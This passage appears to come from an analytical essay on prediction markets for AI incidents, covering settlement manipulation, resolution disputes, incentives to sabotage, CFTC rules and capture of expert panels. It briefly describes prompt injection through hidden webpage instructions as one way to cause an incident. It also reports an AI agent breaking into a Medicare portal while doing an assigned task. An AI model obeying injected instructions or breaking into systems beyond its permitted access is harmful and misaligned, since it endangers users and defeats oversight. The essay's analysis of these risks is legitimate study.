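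In August, Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average price, which it soon calculated over the final 60 seconds. A ten-second push could then move the settlement price by only a sixth as much as before. The unusual orders largely disappeared, and those that remained no longer changed who won. A group of 921 suspected wallets made $7.4 million in suspicious periods in the 79 days before the switch, and $8,000 in the 79 days after it.

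Dai and colleagues identified the suspects by their profits, so some may just have been lucky, and lucky traders would have done worse afterwards anyway. The change in who won is better evidence because it doesn't depend on selecting past winners.

A contract on M has the same weakness as the original Bitcoin contract, because a single announcement settles it. A contract on the number of incidents over a year would be harder to manipulate with a single act. But averaging the price protected the Bitcoin contract because a manipulator could afford to move the price for only a few seconds. D controls its own reports all year, so a year-long count would give less protection against D.

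### Disputes over what counts

Somebody also has to decide whether an event counts as an AI incident. Manifold ran a play-money market called *10. The first real AI safety incident will occur*, based on a prediction for 2025 by the Forbes writer Rob Toews. Toews said that no such incident had yet happened and had in mind something like a model secretly copying itself to another server. The market's creator promised to follow Toews's decision, even if everyone else disagreed.

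Toews was judging his own forecast. When the price was 40%, one trader commented that he would have bet it down to 20% if the ruling hadn't depended on Toews, whose past decisions he found questionable. So the price may have been as much a forecast of Toews's ruling as of what AI would do.

The same trader then set up a stricter market, *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?*, with a separate contract for each kind of incident. An incident counted as serious only if it caused a death, a serious injury or more than $100,000 of damage. It counted as misaligned behaviour only if it was also unambiguous that the AI had acted maliciously and intentionally, pursuing goals that neither its user nor its developer had intended.

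Another trader objected that nothing would ever meet this standard, and that the result would "say more about the resolver than the question". He suggested using public databases of AI incidents instead. The creator agreed to consult them but still wanted official confirmation that AI was directly involved.

OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal while working on an assigned task. A judge could rule that the contract on misaligned behaviour pays nothing because the agent was pursuing its assigned goal by forbidden means, or that it pays because nobody had intended a break-in. Traders with money on the answer would have a reason to lobby the judge, and D would be best placed to do so because it would know most about what its agent did.

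### When a bet rewards causing harm

Someone who holds Yes contracts gains if an incident becomes more likely. The gain is

number of contracts × increase in the chance of a report

and causing harm pays if this exceeds the cost, including the risk of punishment. Suppose a trader buys 100,000 contracts at 5 cents for $5,000. If he can raise the chance of a report from 5% to 65%, his contracts are worth $60,000 more.

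Thin markets limit the reward because his purchases push up the price. With Hanson's automated market maker, somebody who can guarantee a report can make at most

*b* × ln(1 ÷ current price)

which is about $30,000 when *b* is $10,000 and the price is 5 cents. The money comes from the sponsor and from traders who sold Yes. Paying a tester to spend $5,000 investigating M required a *b* of about $780,000. In that market, with an opening price of 2 cents, a saboteur could make about $3 million. A sponsor can't fund research through the market without also offering a prize for sabotage.

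One person might be able to cause an AI incident, whereas starting a war takes an army. An attacker could use prompt injection, hiding instructions on a webpage that M's agents are likely to read. An employee of a customer could quietly delete a database's backup and then give M access to the database. Either person could already bet against D's shares, but a single incident might barely move the share price of a very large company, while the event contract would go from 5 cents to $1.

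The exchange could exclude incidents that people cause on purpose, as Mantic's contract on loss of control excludes misuse. But somebody would then have to prove what the attacker intended, and the price would not reflect the risk of attacks, which D also needs to know about.

Paying people to cause failures is useful if nobody gets hurt. Software companies already pay outsiders who find security flaws. D could set up a copy of M with fake patient records and list a contract on whether anyone will get the copy to reveal a record by Friday. A trader who bought Yes and then got it to reveal a record would deserve the profit.

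### The Policy Analysis Market

In 2003, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, planned the Policy Analysis Market, where traders would bet on economic and military events in the Middle East. Hanson had helped to design it. Critics feared that terrorists would profit from their own attacks or place misleading bets to draw attention away from their real targets. The Pentagon cancelled the market before it opened.

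Rasooly and Rozzi point out that traders could not have bet on where or when terrorists would attack. The economist Joseph Stiglitz objected instead that manipulation in a market with few traders could create "a false sense of security or an equally false sense of alarm". The field experiment on Manifold supports this concern, which also applies to M, where the person deciding whether to keep a safeguard might be reading a false price.

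The worry that prediction markets could reward attacks may be stronger for AI than it was for terrorism. A terrorist group has motives much larger than a $30,000 prize, and an attack is dangerous for the people who carry it out. For someone who can make a chatbot misbehave from home, the prize may be a sufficient motive.

### United States rules on forbidden contracts

The CFTC can forbid event contracts in five categories listed in the statute, such as war and unlawful activity, if it finds them contrary to the public interest. According to the law firm Cahill, the agency banned all five categories in 2011 without defining them or specifically requiring the statute's public-interest analysis. Nearly every attempt to apply the rule led to a dispute.

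The final rule of 4 December 2026 replaces the blanket bans with a two-step public-interest test, as Gayed (2026) reports in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*. The CFTC will have 90 days to review a contract and can block it, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026). The rule takes effect 60 days after publication, according to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026). Under the CFTC's June proposal, a review would count as concluded if the agency issued no order against the contract, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

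The campaign group Public Citizen wanted a stricter approach. Holman, in *Public Citizen Comment to CFTC on Regulating Prediction Markets*, argued that contracts on war, terrorism and assassination are open to abuse by officials with inside information and may lead people to manipulate the events for profit.

AI incidents are not on the statute's list, but some might fall under "unlawful activity", which covers anything illegal under federal or state law. A contract on M giving bad medical advice probably wouldn't fall under that category, but one on an AI agent breaking into a government computer might, although it is unclear whether a break-in that no person intended counts as unlawful activity.

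M's contract may have more trouble with another requirement. Dai and colleagues note that US law requires every listed contract to be "not readily susceptible to manipulation". An exchange would find it hard to argue that a contract meets this requirement if D can settle it by deciding whether to publish a report.

### Capturing a panel

Yglesias began by complaining about experts, saying that coal and oil interests already paid people to mislead the public about climate science. Hanson replied that some measures are easier to corrupt than others, and that market prices are especially hard to corrupt. For a thin market on M, the comparison favours markets less than Hanson suggests, but panels also have weaknesses.

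Suppose D's five specialists put the chance of an incident at 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 15%, which averages 5%. If D quietly replaces the specialist who said 15% with one who says 3%, the average falls to 2.6%. This has nearly the same effect as pushing the market price to 2 cents, but it costs D no money and nobody can profit by correcting it.

The median would protect the result, because it is 3% before and after the replacement. But it would also hide the fifth specialist's estimate if she was worried because she alone knew that the monitor was off.

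D can also influence a panel without changing its members. It can leave an unfavorable test out of the file, hint at future consulting work, or ask for a softer summary. This can be harder to trace than a trade, because a friendly phone call leaves no record, while trades are recorded and Polymarket's are public.

An independent body could make capture harder by drawing five members at random from a list of fifty specialists. D would then have to win over about thirty of the fifty beforehand to expect three friendly members. The body could also publish the first-round estimates and the reasons for any changes, and let a dissenting member publish her own conclusion.

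On the other hand, a stranger can't move a panel's estimate by spending $541. The competitor would have to persuade or bribe particular people, who could report the attempt. Panel members can also question a claim before they accept it, while an automated market maker accepts every order.

Panellists also have much less reason to cause an incident. A panellist who says 20% gets a better Brier score if D reports nothing than if it reports an incident, so paying her for her own score does not reward sabotage. A prize for the most accurate panellist might reward it, because her 20% would beat a colleague's 5% only if an incident happened. An organiser can avoid this by paying each panellist for her own score rather than her rank.
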